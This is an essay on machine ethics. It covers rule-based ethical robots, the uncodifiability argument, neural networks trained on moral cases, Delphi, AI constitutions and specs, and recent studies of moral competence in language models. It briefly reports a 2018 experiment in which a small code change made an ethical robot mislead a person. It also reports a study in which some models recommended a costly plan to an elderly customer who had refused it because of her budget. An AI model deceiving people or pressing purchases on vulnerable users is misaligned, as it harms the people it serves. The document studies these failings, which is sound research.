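In 2014 Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, roboticists in Bristol, built a robot that predicted the consequences of its actions instead of matching them to a list. It tested its possible next moves in an internal simulation of itself and its surroundings, and predicted how each would affect everyone there. If its choice made no difference to a human's safety, it chose the move that was safest for itself. Otherwise it chose the move that left the human in the least danger.

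The "humans" in the trials were other small wheeled robots, and the danger was an area of the floor that stood for a hole. When one of these robots headed for the hole, the ethical robot left its own route and intercepted it every time. The roboticists then ran 33 trials in which two robots headed for the hole at once. The ethical robot saved neither in 14 trials, one in most of the others, and occasionally both. It failed because it kept re-evaluating which robot to save, and when both were in similar danger it turned from one to the other until it was too late to save either.

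The robot had full information about the situation, including where everybody was and what would happen to them, but the ranking did not settle ties. A rule that made the robot stick to its first choice would have helped, but the roboticists would have had to see the need for one. A lifeguard with two swimmers in trouble would swim to one of them, even if she could give no reason for choosing that one.

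Winfield later worked with the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher on proving that such robots choose as their designers intend. In 2018 he and Dieter Vanderelst showed that a small change to the code was enough to turn an ethical robot, which helped a person in a guessing game, into one that misled her. More recently, some developers have used explicit rules, written as "constitutions", to train language models.

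### The uncodifiability argument

A more careful designer might have avoided the problems with the porter, the badly described murder and the two robots, but a group of philosophers influenced by Aristotle deny that any amount of care would be enough to codify morality. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle and thoughtful a moral code was, applying it mechanically would strike one as wrong in some cases. This is the uncodifiability thesis: no finite set of general rules captures everything morally relevant. Martha Nussbaum, who holds this thesis, still gives rules a limited role, but she thinks that people need judgement to know whether and how to apply one.

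Nussbaum's main reason is that a general rule can mention only features that could come up again, such as being a friend or being ill. But a good friend cares about this particular person, with whom she shares a history that nobody else could have, and that history can affect what she ought to do. Stuart Hampshire made a broader claim, which he called the inexhaustibility of description. He argued that any description of a situation, however long, leaves out further truths, some of which might matter.

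If rules are not enough, good people must rely on something else. Graff, who draws on all three philosophers, calls it moral sensitivity, the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally, and how. Nussbaum compares it to playing jazz, and Hampshire to translating a text. A good translator can defend her choice of a word, but she could not write instructions that would let someone with no feel for the language make the same choices. The skill also resembles perception. A considerate visitor often just sees that her host is tired and ought to be left alone, much as she recognises his face without comparing it with a list of features.

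William Hasselberger used these ideas to criticize "morality algorithms" in an essay for *Persons Without Qualities*, a 2019 special issue of Social Research. He argued that many inputs to moral deliberation cannot be quantified, including the relevant features of the situation, its context and even the right criterion for judging it. He added that following a formula differs from acting out of an understanding of what is good or justified. This second point applies mainly to full moral agency, since a machine that followed a formula could still have functional morality if its formula was good enough.

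Graff argues that it would not be good enough, and he returns to the man who refuses his medicine. Whether the robot should alert the family depends on whether the man can still make his own decisions, but also on how he gets on with his family, who may be overbearing in different ways and to different degrees. A programmer could try a more general rule, such as alerting the family only if they are appropriately concerned about his health. The robot would then need further rules to recognise appropriate concern, and people show concern through their tone of voice, how often they visit and countless small gestures. A daughter who calls every day may be devoted or controlling, so a rule that counted phone calls would need another rule to interpret them.

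In GenEth's test, the ethicists largely agreed about reminding patients to take their medicine. Graff's example does not contradict that result, because the ethicists were judging short descriptions and did not have to tell from a daughter's voice what sort of daughter she was.

### How much the gaps matter

The argument applies only to rules that mention recognisable moral features, such as refusal or concern. It doesn't show that no program could do what a good nurse does. Her brain is finite, and if a computer could in principle simulate it, some program would reproduce her verdicts, even if no line of the program mentioned concern. Groff and Symons (2023) are suitably careful in claiming that full virtue in Aristotle's sense "resists a straightforwardly algorithmic treatment". Graff himself accepts that neural networks are more flexible than explicit rules, but he has a separate objection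 to learning from examples.

Even for explicit rules, it matters how often exceptions come up and how bad they are. McDowell claims that the code will go wrong in some cases, but that could mean one case in a million. Nussbaum's point about friendship doesn't settle how often or how badly rules fail either. Nobody else has Ruth's history with Sam, but her conduct that morning was wrong because he was relying on her and she could have phoned, and both of those features could easily come up again. Some unrepeatable features surely do change what people ought to do, but how many of a robot's decisions they would change is an empirical question.

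Graff grants that many humans are not especially sensitive either, and that a rule-based machine might avoid some of their biases. A hospital whose staff give some patients less pain relief out of prejudice might do better with a fixed dose schedule, even if it suited a few patients badly.

Another advantage of explicit rules is that engineers can inspect them before anybody gets hurt. With GenEth, an engineer can trace each decision to a clause of the principle and each clause to the cases behind it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) describes a program whose designers rank principles such as doing no harm and not damaging property. Other components label each available action with the principles it would violate, and the program picks the action that is least unethical by the ranking. Because the ranking is explicit and does not change in use, engineers can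 verify the program's choices in advance by proof.

Such a proof covers the program's choice but not the labels the choice depends on. Suppose a drone with a failing engine must land on either a barn or a field, and its vision system misclassifies a tent in the field as a bale of hay. Given that label, the program correctly picks the field, as the engineers proved it would, and the drone hits the campers. Charisi and colleagues accept that there are many ways to turn sensor readings into statements a program can reason about, and that designers have to reduce each moral term to one interpretation, preferably a clear one. The uncodifiability argument is mostly about that reduction, so a proof that takes the reduction for granted does not answer it.

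Graff answers the point about human fallibility by arguing that people can improve in a general way. When somebody acts badly, others point out what she overlooked, and in serious cases the courts step in. If she could not learn from this at all, nobody would trust her with morally important tasks. A rule set improves only when somebody adds a rule, which fixes one fault without making the machine more sensitive in general. After Sam's complaint, for example, Ruth might phone her dentist the next time she is running late, whereas a robot given a new rule about phoning Sam would phone only Sam.

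Graff draws a real contrast but slightly overstates it. GenEth recomputes its principle when it receives a new case, and a feature that an ethicist adds because of one case can affect many later ones. Engineers can also copy a repair to every robot overnight, whereas Ruth's lesson improves only Ruth. And a robot in use normally has an organisation behind it, whose staff can learn from a complaint in the general way Graff describes and look for similar faults. But the rule set cannot notice for itself that something is missing, so it needs people who notice and have the power to change it, and it becomes more dangerous the longer they take.

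### Where rules are enough

Graff still thinks rule-based machines could work where designers can list nearly all the features that might matter and state without exceptions how they matter. The "toy" worlds of chess and Go, which Hasselberger and Lott (2023) discuss in *Where lies the grail?*, are an extreme case, because the goal is exact and only a fixed set of facts can be relevant. Ordinary life has no such limits, but institutions sometimes impose them on purpose. When a disaster leaves more casualties than doctors can treat, staff in most countries follow a checklist or decision tree to decide who comes first. Graff suggests this is partly because people want these decisions to be impersonal, so that a patient's shared history with the nurse does not count.

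He offers two rough guides to finding such settings. First, the decision should belong to what Hampshire called public morality, where somebody acts for a public body and has to rely on reasons that most people would accept. Second, officials should not need discretion to make it. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why the first guide is not enough. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay their benefits, usually because of innocent administrative mistakes. Several members of parliament and journalists partly blamed officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms instead of the individual facts. Paying benefits is a public task, but it is hard to write a rule that distinguishes fraud from an honest mistake.

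*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) instead draws the boundary by the kind of duty. It proposes that designers of machines such as self-driving cars should leave aside what Kant called duties of virtue and concentrate on duties of right, which require that each person's actions leave room for everyone else's freedom. Duties of right are better suited to rules, because a driver can respect a pedestrian's right of way without knowing anything about her. Graff would still expect driving to call for some discretion, but he allows that society might accept cars that sometimes decide wrongly if they save many people whom human drivers would have killed.

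Anderson and Anderson would also keep machines from making any decision on which ethicists disagree. This is a sensible default, but Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that not acting is itself a decision with moral consequences. During the day, a reminder robot could keep to its schedule and pass every refusal to a nurse who knows the family, which would avoid most of Graff's difficulty. But if the man refuses his heart medicine at three in the morning and the nurse does not answer, the designers will have had to decide whether the robot telephones his daughter or waits.

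## Moral judgement as a skill learned from examples

An experienced night nurse would probably know whether to telephone the man's daughter but might find it hard to explain how she knew, as one would expect if moral judgement is a skill. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. Most cyclists, for example, know how to keep their balance without knowing what they do with the handlebars. Graff thinks moral sensitivity is know-how of this kind. People acquire it by practising under the guidance of adults who already have it, and nobody could acquire it just by memorising true statements about right and wrong.

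In 1990 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineering professor, described how skill in moral judgement might develop. They had studied pilots, drivers and chess players, and thought people learning to be good went through the same five stages. The table compares their driving example with a parallel one about honesty.

| Stage | Driving | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Changes gear at a fixed speed | Never tells a lie |
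| Advanced beginner | Also listens to the engine | Learns from cases that it is all right to keep quiet about a surprise party |
| Competent | Decides what to attend to on a tricky slip road, and is shaken if it goes badly | Decides what matters most in a difficult conversation, and is sorry if it goes badly |
| Proficient | Feels at once that the car is too fast for a wet bend, then decides whether to brake | Sees at once that a friend wants comfort, then decides what to say |
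| Expert | Eases off without deciding to | Says the right thing without deciding to |

Learners rely mostly on rules as novices and very little once they become experts. The Dreyfus brothers held that learners got beyond competence only if they cared how things turned out. They were arguing partly against the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who had put reasoning from universal principles at the top of his scale of moral development. Someone who always reasoned from such principles seemed to them more like a competent learner than an expert.

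Francisco Varela, one of the two biologists behind the idea of self-production, made a similar case in his lectures *Ethical Know-How*. He pointed out that people spend most of the day coping without deliberation. They start to reason when something breaks down, as when a man out walking finds his wallet gone. Varela thought ethicists had studied the breakdowns and neglected the coping. He took his account of moral growth from the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who observed that anyone would be alarmed to see a child about to fall into a well. A person becomes good by extending that response to similar situations, so her moral growth depends greatly on which situations she sees as similar.

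The comparison with driving has a weakness, because moral mistakes can go uncorrected for much longer. A driver who takes a bend too fast finds out within seconds, but a manager may belittle her staff for twenty years, with growing ease, because nobody dares to tell her. Practice improves people only when something corrects them, so ease and confidence are poor evidence of moral expertise.

A morally skilled person also has to notice when a situation calls for a response. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) gives the example of an elderly woman who boards a full bus. Anyone who notices her and the lack of seats knows what to do, and a passenger who stays seated has often just failed to look up. Thought experiments leave out this perception-like part of moral sensitivity because they supply the problem and the options.

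### Early attempts to train the skill

Between 2006 and 2022, a few researchers tried to give machines something like this skill, using systems that were tiny by today's standards.

Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, thinks moral reasoning needs no principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests Aristotle as the forefather of this view because he held that "judgment depends on perception". When critics asked Dancy how people could learn right from wrong without principles, he suggested that neural networks might show how. Guarini (2006) explored this suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*. According to Graff, he trained a network on the verdicts of 60 college students, and it extended them to new cases with some accuracy.

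Guarini later examined how such a network did this. Every case described Jack or Jill killing the other or allowing the other to die, usually with a motive or a consequence. The network received each case one phrase at a time, each coded as a list of numbers. It combined each phrase with a stored record of the earlier ones in a middle layer of 24 units and produced a single number, which was meant to be 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. "Jill kills Jack to make money", for example, should give −1. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. It learned slowly, and sometimes not at all, when he corrected it only at the end of each case, but much better when he corrected it throughout the case.

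Some of the cases were modelled on an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, you wake up connected to a violinist whose admirers have kidnapped you because he needs your kidneys to survive. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Some people accept disconnecting the violinist but reject the abortion, on the grounds that disconnecting him only lets him die whereas abortion kills. Guarini trained the network to make the same distinction using four cases of each kind, and it correctly classified all 66 new cases of these two kinds.

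He then treated the 24 numbers in the middle layer as coordinates in a space where cases the network handled alike lay close together. Killing and revenge moved a case towards the impermissible side, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way. Guarini concluded that the network had acquired what philosophers call contributory standards, such as the standard that killing counts against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. This conclusion is awkward for Dancy, who rejects even such modest principles.

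*Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) describes an odd result for a case in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from a burden that would have kept her in bed for nine months. The network classed the case as impermissible, as its training required, but placed it closer to the permissible cases in the space. People who read Thomson sometimes notice a resemblance like this and change their minds. The network could not detect the resemblance or give a reason for any verdict. Guarini had already found in 2006 that revising verdicts was harder for networks than reaching them.

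The network also never had to notice which details of a situation mattered, as a passenger on the bus must, because Guarini had chosen its inputs in advance. They were only the two people, the act and fourteen possible motives and consequences.

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, grant that a machine trained on praiseworthy decisions might reach the level of a nice teenager, who means well and has good habits, but they deny that it could become wise. People need wisdom when, for instance, honesty conflicts with kindness, and they think a trained machine could weigh such things only arbitrarily. Guarini's network is a small counterexample. It weighed killing against escape from a burden, and the weights were not arbitrary, because they came from the verdicts in the training cases. Groff and Symons have a stronger argument about really unfamiliar cases,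 where the learned weights might not be right.

Berberich and Diepold wanted a machine that acted well, not one that only judged. They proposed, but did not build, a machine that would imitate moral exemplars (unusually good people). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which is a formula that scores what happens, and the machine tries actions and learns to favour those that score well. But nobody knows how to write such a formula for a good life. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program instead observes what the exemplar does and estimates the reward function that best explains it. The machine then trains on that estimate.

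The two researchers considered Plutarch, the Bible and reports about Muhammad as sources of exemplary conduct, but found the material too scanty and too remote from modern life. They suggested instead recording how many ordinary people respond to a standard set of situations. These people would not be saints, but the researchers expected them to behave better than usual because they would know they were being recorded.

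Even perfect recordings of people's conduct would not show which values produced it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published early algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, noted that many reward functions explain the same conduct equally well. One of them scores everything as zero, so any conduct is as good as any other. A man who gives up his seat on the bus to a woman may value her comfort, the other passengers' approval or the chance to stretch his legs.

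Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, noted that a survey of more than fifty machine ethics systems had found none that focused mainly on virtue ethics. He thought designers could build virtuous machines if they defined each virtue by its function instead of trying to reproduce everything that virtue involves in humans. The virtues would then vary with the job, so a companion robot for old people would need different ones from a self-driving car.

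A year later, Stenseke (2022) put this into practice in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*. He placed learning agents in a simulated version of the tragedy of the commons, in which each agent gains by taking more of a shared resource but all of them lose if everyone does so. The agents' virtues were dispositions to act in certain ways, which they developed through experience. The reward that guided their learning, which Stenseke set from the top down, represented *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for a flourishing life. The agents learned to deal with the problems of cooperation.

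That shows dispositions can develop by trial and error, but the designer still decides what they develop towards. If the designer had defined flourishing as owning the most grain, the agents would presumably have learned to hoard it. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi studied this dependence by giving learning agents different moral rewards and observing how they treated one another.

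### The pupil who adds two

Anyone who trains a machine on examples hopes it will go on in the same way in new cases. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what "the same way" means. In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher teaches a pupil to write series of numbers and tests him on "add 2" with numbers below 1000. When the teacher tells him to carry on past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, but the pupil is baffled because he thinks he *is* carrying on in the same way.

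Everything the pupil wrote earlier fits "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that" just as well as it fits "add 2", so we can't simply say that he misunderstood the rule. More examples below 1000 would not have helped, and with examples up to 2000 the same problem could have arisen after 2000. The teacher could give him a second rule for interpreting the first, but he might interpret that one oddly too and need a third. At some point there are no more explanations to give, and people go on in the way that comes naturally to them. Wittgenstein compared the pupil to somebody who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip to the wrist.

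Moral teaching leaves the same gap. Suppose a girl, Nina, has learned to keep her friends' secrets, which so far have been about a bad mark, a surprise party and a crush. Then a friend tells her that his stepfather beats him, and begs her not to tell anyone. Her experience so far fits the rule "keep every secret", but it also fits "keep a secret unless somebody is in danger" and even "keep secrets until the end of term". Her parents may have told her that serious secrets are different, but she would still have to know what counts as serious. Still, many children would feel that this secret was not like the others, and most adults would agree.

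On Wittgenstein's view, people can agree like this because they share a form of life. The philosopher Stanley Cavell said this includes a sense of humour, of what is outrageous and of "what is similar to what else". Graff traces these shared reactions partly to biology and partly to upbringing. A child follows a pointing finger before anyone teaches her to, and what she learns from that makes further teaching possible. When an adult asks Nina how she would feel in the boy's place, the question helps because she can already imagine it.

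### Graff's doubts about trained networks

A neural network has neither the biology nor the upbringing, and Graff argues that its training cannot make up for them. In training, the network receives a description with only a label, such as "wrong" or "wrong to this degree". A parent who tells a child off also conveys what was wrong with the act, through her tone of voice and the comparisons she draws. Graff imagines a care robot that has learned to stop a forgetful patient from ordering food that contains gluten. The purpose is to protect the man's health, but the robot may have learned only to react to things that look like bread. If so, it will also stop him from buying gluten-free bread when that comes on the market.

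Graff gives two reasons to doubt that more examples would solve this, even though networks did eventually learn to recognise pictures and to write. First, a picture contains all the information the network needs, but what matters morally may include a tone of voice or years of shared memories, which are hard to put into a training example. Second, society keeps changing. Nobody in 1995 could have trained a machine on when it is rude to fly a drone over a neighbour's garden, but people seeing their first drone usually had some idea.

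Graff accepts that a network could in principle act as well as a good person, or better, but he denies that anyone could be confident of this in advance. When Ruth breaks her promise, Sam judges her partly by how she defends herself. Cavell observed that it matters whether such a person tried to call the promise off first, and what tone she uses to give her reason, because these show whether she is aware of what she has done. People can judge a network only by its record, and Wittgenstein's pupil had a perfect record up to 1000. If the network goes wrong, they can retrain it on more labelled cases, but they cannot tell whether it has grasped the point of them.

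This is a good argument against relying on test scores alone. But the human signs are not very reliable either, since a practised liar can say "I see your point" in exactly the right tone. Engineers can also look inside a network for evidence beyond tone of voice and past performance, which Sam cannot do with Ruth. Guarini looked inside his network and found a mismatch that did not show in its verdicts. This is much harder with a network that has billions of connections.

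Graff's argument can be turned into predictions about machines that learn morality from labelled examples:

- Even machines with excellent test scores will make mistakes that strike people as absurd.
- Small changes to a case that people consider irrelevant will sometimes reverse a machine's verdict.
- Machines will do much worse than people when a situation contains something new, such as a new technology.
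- Explaining to a machine why a decision was wrong will not improve its later decisions.
- Retraining will fix the kind of case it covers, but will not reliably improve the machine's judgement elsewhere.

The first two need a comparison with human beings, who also make absurd mistakes and change their verdicts when a question is reworded. Researchers can now check all five on language models, a much more capable kind of network that learns mostly from ordinary writing.

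### Every learner needs a head start

Examples alone don't settle how a learner, human or machine, should judge new cases. Suppose moral cases vary in only ten features, each either present or absent. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible cases. A learner who knows the right verdict on 1,000 of them has 24 left, and there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to assign verdicts to those. All of these assignments fit what the learner has seen. For any one of the 24 cases, the act is wrong in half of the assignments and permissible in the other half, so a learner with no preference among them can do no better than chance. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that every learner therefore needs a bias, meaning a tendency to favour some generalisations over others that fit the examples equally well.

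Children must have such tendencies too. Berberich and Diepold find a version of this idea in Aristotle, who held that people acquire the virtues by habit but have a natural capacity to do so. They recommend that designers of machines follow the same order, first building a system that can form character traits, then putting it in surroundings where it can learn good ones.

If this is right, Graff needs to show more than that networks lack a human body and upbringing. In this argument, body and upbringing matter because they give people the right tendencies to generalise, and a machine might get those tendencies in another way. A network's tendencies depend on its structure, its training and what it has already learned. Guarini never told his network which cases resembled which. Its similarity space emerged as a by-product of learning to classify the cases, and he remarks that adults also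 give children little detail about what is similar to what.

This is only mildly encouraging for designers. Guarini chose the fourteen motives and consequences and supplied the verdicts in the training cases, so human judgement had already determined much of what the network would treat as similar. A defender of Graff could say that the network got its tendencies from somebody who shares our form of life. If so, a machine might be able to acquire far more of them from the enormous amount people have written about how they live.

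## Language models trained on the written record of moral life

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous amount of unlabelled writing, a stage called pretraining. Suppose a passage tells how Ruth forgot her promise to drive Sam to hospital and breaks off at "When she finally rang, Sam was". A model that gives "furious" a higher probability than "delighted" has learned something about how people react to broken promises.

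The training text includes advice columns, court judgments, novels and family rows on internet forums, in which people give reasons and excuses and others explain why the excuses are inadequate. Pretraining is therefore much richer than the training Graff criticised, in which a network receives only a case and a label. But the model learns all of this second-hand and has never owed anyone an apology itself. The record is also lopsided, because people write about quarrels more often than about ordinary reliability, such as a neighbour turning up on time, and they leave out much of what everyone present could see.

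Researchers can find traces of this material inside the models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that decoded moral categories from a model's internal activity, which suggests that such categories can form without explicitly moral training. They can also be brittle, in that a model's judgment of a particular case may contradict a principle it endorses in general.

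### Delphi, a textbook of verdicts

In 2021 a team mostly from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI tried to teach a language model morality directly. Their system, Delphi, is now mainly of historical interest, but it was the largest test yet of learning from labelled cases. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes its final version. The team took a pretrained model with 11 billion parameters, which already had some training on common-sense questions, and trained it further on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, compared with the 59 cases Guarini had used. The judgements came mainly from educated white Americans who did small online tasks for pay.

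Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It agreed with the workers on 92.8% of the judgements held out of its training data, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to teach morality explicitly, but the comparison favoured Delphi, which had been trained on over a million examples of these workers' judgements. The older GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included a few dozen examples, so part of its original gap with Delphi probably arose because the prompt hadn't shown what sort of answer was expected.

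A harder test used 259 situations that the team built by adding details to simple ones. Whenever an added detail made people's judgement harsher or milder, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction. It moved by the same amount in 74.5% of cases.

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi also made mistakes people rarely make on unusual queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". It classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. To correct some of these errors, the team built a hybrid system that combines Delphi with written rules such as "do not kill". Given a phrase about committing genocide for the greater good, a program splits it into parts and collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on rewordings of the whole. It adds verdicts from the rules, marks which verdicts contradict one another, and looks for the final verdict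 that best fits the rest.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, thought the whole project rested on a mistake. A crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox can come very close because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. They denied that morality has an answer of this kind for an average to approach. People form their ethics, they argued, by debating what most of them currently accept and dissenting from it, and a list of situations paired with verdicts leaves out that debate. The situations are also described without their context. They cited an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they had to act in virtual reality than when they read a text.

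They added that Delphi has no agency, so it cannot take part in a debate or answer for a verdict. The workers could have done both, but they neither made nor controlled the new judgements that Delphi produced.

The complaint about missing debate is very strong against Delphi's training pairs but weaker against pretraining, because people's writing includes a lot of debate. A current model can reproduce the case against a majority view, which Delphi's answers were too short to include, but it still does not take part in the debate as someone with a grievance or a vote.

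### Training towards a described character

After pretraining, a model can continue a swindler's letter as readily as a saint's, so developers train it further to respond more consistently. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the document directly in training, to produce artificial examples and to rank possible responses. The constitution replaced a 2023 version that consisted largely of instructions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), one reason for the change was that Claude struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. Defenders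 of the uncodifiability thesis would have expected this difficulty, though a company's decision to rewrite a document is not a controlled test of the thesis.

The new constitution relies mainly on judgement. It explains principles and the reasons for them, and keeps a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons. Askell and colleagues want Claude's ethics to stay close to values recognisable within major strands of the human ethical tradition. They also consider what people have written and thought about ethics a better resource than anything they could put in the document. Their view is therefore close to the blueprint claim, except that the written record takes the place of an upbringing.

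OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. Much of the Spec concerns whose instructions prevail. In an earlier version, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that earlier version, calls this a "deontological chain of command", meaning one based on duties and rules.

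Such an order can settle whether a user may override a shop's instructions to its chatbot, but not what a considerate person would say to Sam. The Spec therefore also covers honesty, sensitive topics and style, and somebody or something has to judge how these apply. OpenAI adds guidance as new problems come up, much as the ethicists added features to GenEth. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes made on August 18, 2026, including clearer principles on how a model should relate to teenagers, guidance on questions with false premises, and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

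Both documents combine rules with judgement, but Anthropic's relies more on judgement. They also draw on human practice differently. Anthropic appeals to an inherited tradition, whereas *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's Spec as changing in response to community feedback and newly discovered cases. Feedback can correct a tradition, but it comes from the people who choose to complain. Neither document guarantees how a model will behave, and Guo and Wolfe's article introduces tests that measure how far OpenAI's models depart from the Spec.

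### Good answers and good reasons

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. It invites doubters to test one on any moral problem, and the answers are often impressive. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, quotes the philosopher Joshua May on studies in which many people preferred a model's ethical reasoning even to that of the New York Times's ethics columnist.

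May is nevertheless a sceptic. He and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* in 2026 for evaluating moral competence in language models. It distinguishes moral performance, which means producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A student who has memorised last year's exam paper can perform well with little competence. Language models may do the same, since their training data includes most of the standard moral puzzles and philosophers' commentary on them.

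*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* summarises the roadmap's three difficulties. The facsimile problem is that an answer may reproduce a pattern from the training data rather than result from reasoning about the case. Moral multidimensionality means that many considerations interact, while others that look relevant are not. Pluralism means that moral views differ between cultures, and a model can answer from several incompatible views.

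To address the first difficulty, the roadmap proposes writing questions that no model has seen and that are hard to answer correctly by guessing. One example concerns artificial insemination in a family where a father would also be a half-brother. A model that relied on surface resemblance might answer as though the question were about incest. For the second difficulty, the roadmap proposes that testers vary one detail at a time. For example, it matters morally whether a man lied to his wife to hide a surprise party, but not whether he lied on a Monday.

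Most earlier tests only compared verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) criticises that focus, and *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring models on five abilities: finding the relevant features, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when they need more information. Researchers can use the newer tests to check what Graff's argument implies about machines that learn from examples.

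### Absurd mistakes and changed wording

Graff's argument implied that machines with excellent scores would still make absurd mistakes. Delphi did, and current models still do, though less often. People make strange mistakes too, but few would make the one GPT-5.4 made in a recent study. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine leading models in simulated jobs. In one, a support agent had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive smart-home plan to a confused elderly customer who had already refused an upgrade because of her budget. The price rose in five steps, from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension. GPT-5.4 recommended the plan less often as the price rose to the fourth step, then more often at the fifth, where it would hurt her most.

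Most of the models responded sensibly to the price. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. Across all the jobs, the models' choices usually stayed about the same or moved steadily in one direction as the stakes increased.

The same experiment strongly supported the prediction that irrelevant changes would sometimes reverse a verdict. Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each situation, with the same facts and numbers in different words, and ran each version 100 times. At one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a particular action almost every time with one wording and almost never with another, a difference of 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case.

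Models' judgements of everyday disputes seem steadier. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 2,939 disputes from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4% to 13% that changed when the models were given the same text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

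The second figure is harder to interpret. A man's own account of a quarrel may show contrition or self-pity that a neutral retelling removes, so a human reader might also change her mind. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not test human readers. They did find that verdicts on the same quarrel varied with how they asked for them. When they asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, the verdicts agreed only about two-thirds of the time.

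Averages can hide this instability. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as a physical injury or an act of disloyalty. A model that ranks wrongs should not choose A as worse than B, B as worse than C, and C as worse than A. In 36 of 60 sets of choices, a single ranking fitted a majority of the model's choices on every pair, but it fitted nine-tenths of them in only 8 sets.

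The five models' choices were also affected by which wrong was listed first. Wasson and colleagues compared 30 pairs of sets of choices that differed only in this order, and in 26 pairs the ranking or the circles changed. When they averaged each model's choices over all the sets, four of the five models appeared to share a tidy moral ranking much like most people's. For three of those four, no single set had produced that ranking. Someone who read only the averages would have credited the models with values that none of them applied consistently.

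Wasson and colleagues point out that the order of options affects people too, although an earlier study found that human moral choices generally fit a ranking. The five models had to answer immediately, without first writing out intermediate reasoning. Writing it out can change a model's conclusions.

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) allowed models to reason extensively and got a much more encouraging result. They wrote 1,000 moral cases with the help of language models, then added emotional stories, irrelevant details or old chat logs. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without these additions. Another program converted each list into numbers that represented its meaning, then used them to score how similar the lists were. Lists for the same case scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average,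 compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases.

This improves on earlier work, including Kilov's own, which found that models were poor at separating what matters from distracting detail. One limitation, which Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model that produced the same bland list for every case would look perfectly stable. The scores for unrelated cases suggest that the models didn't do this. A bigger limitation is that listing relevant features is only part of deciding, since people can agree on every consideration and still reach different decisions. Current models may be fairly reliable at naming what matters while their choices still depend on how the question is worded.

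### Unfamiliar situations

There is less evidence on whether models do much worse than people in really new situations. The cases in Kilov and colleagues' test were new, but they mostly combined familiar kinds of problems. van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose recent disputes to reduce the chance that the models had been trained on them, but disputes over matters such as weddings and borrowed money have a long history. None of these studies compared how people and models first respond to a technology that is new to both. The prediction therefore remains open, though it looks less secure than it did for Delphi. A model trained on text about peeping, noise and trespass has plenty of relevant material to use when it first encounters a case about a drone over a garden.

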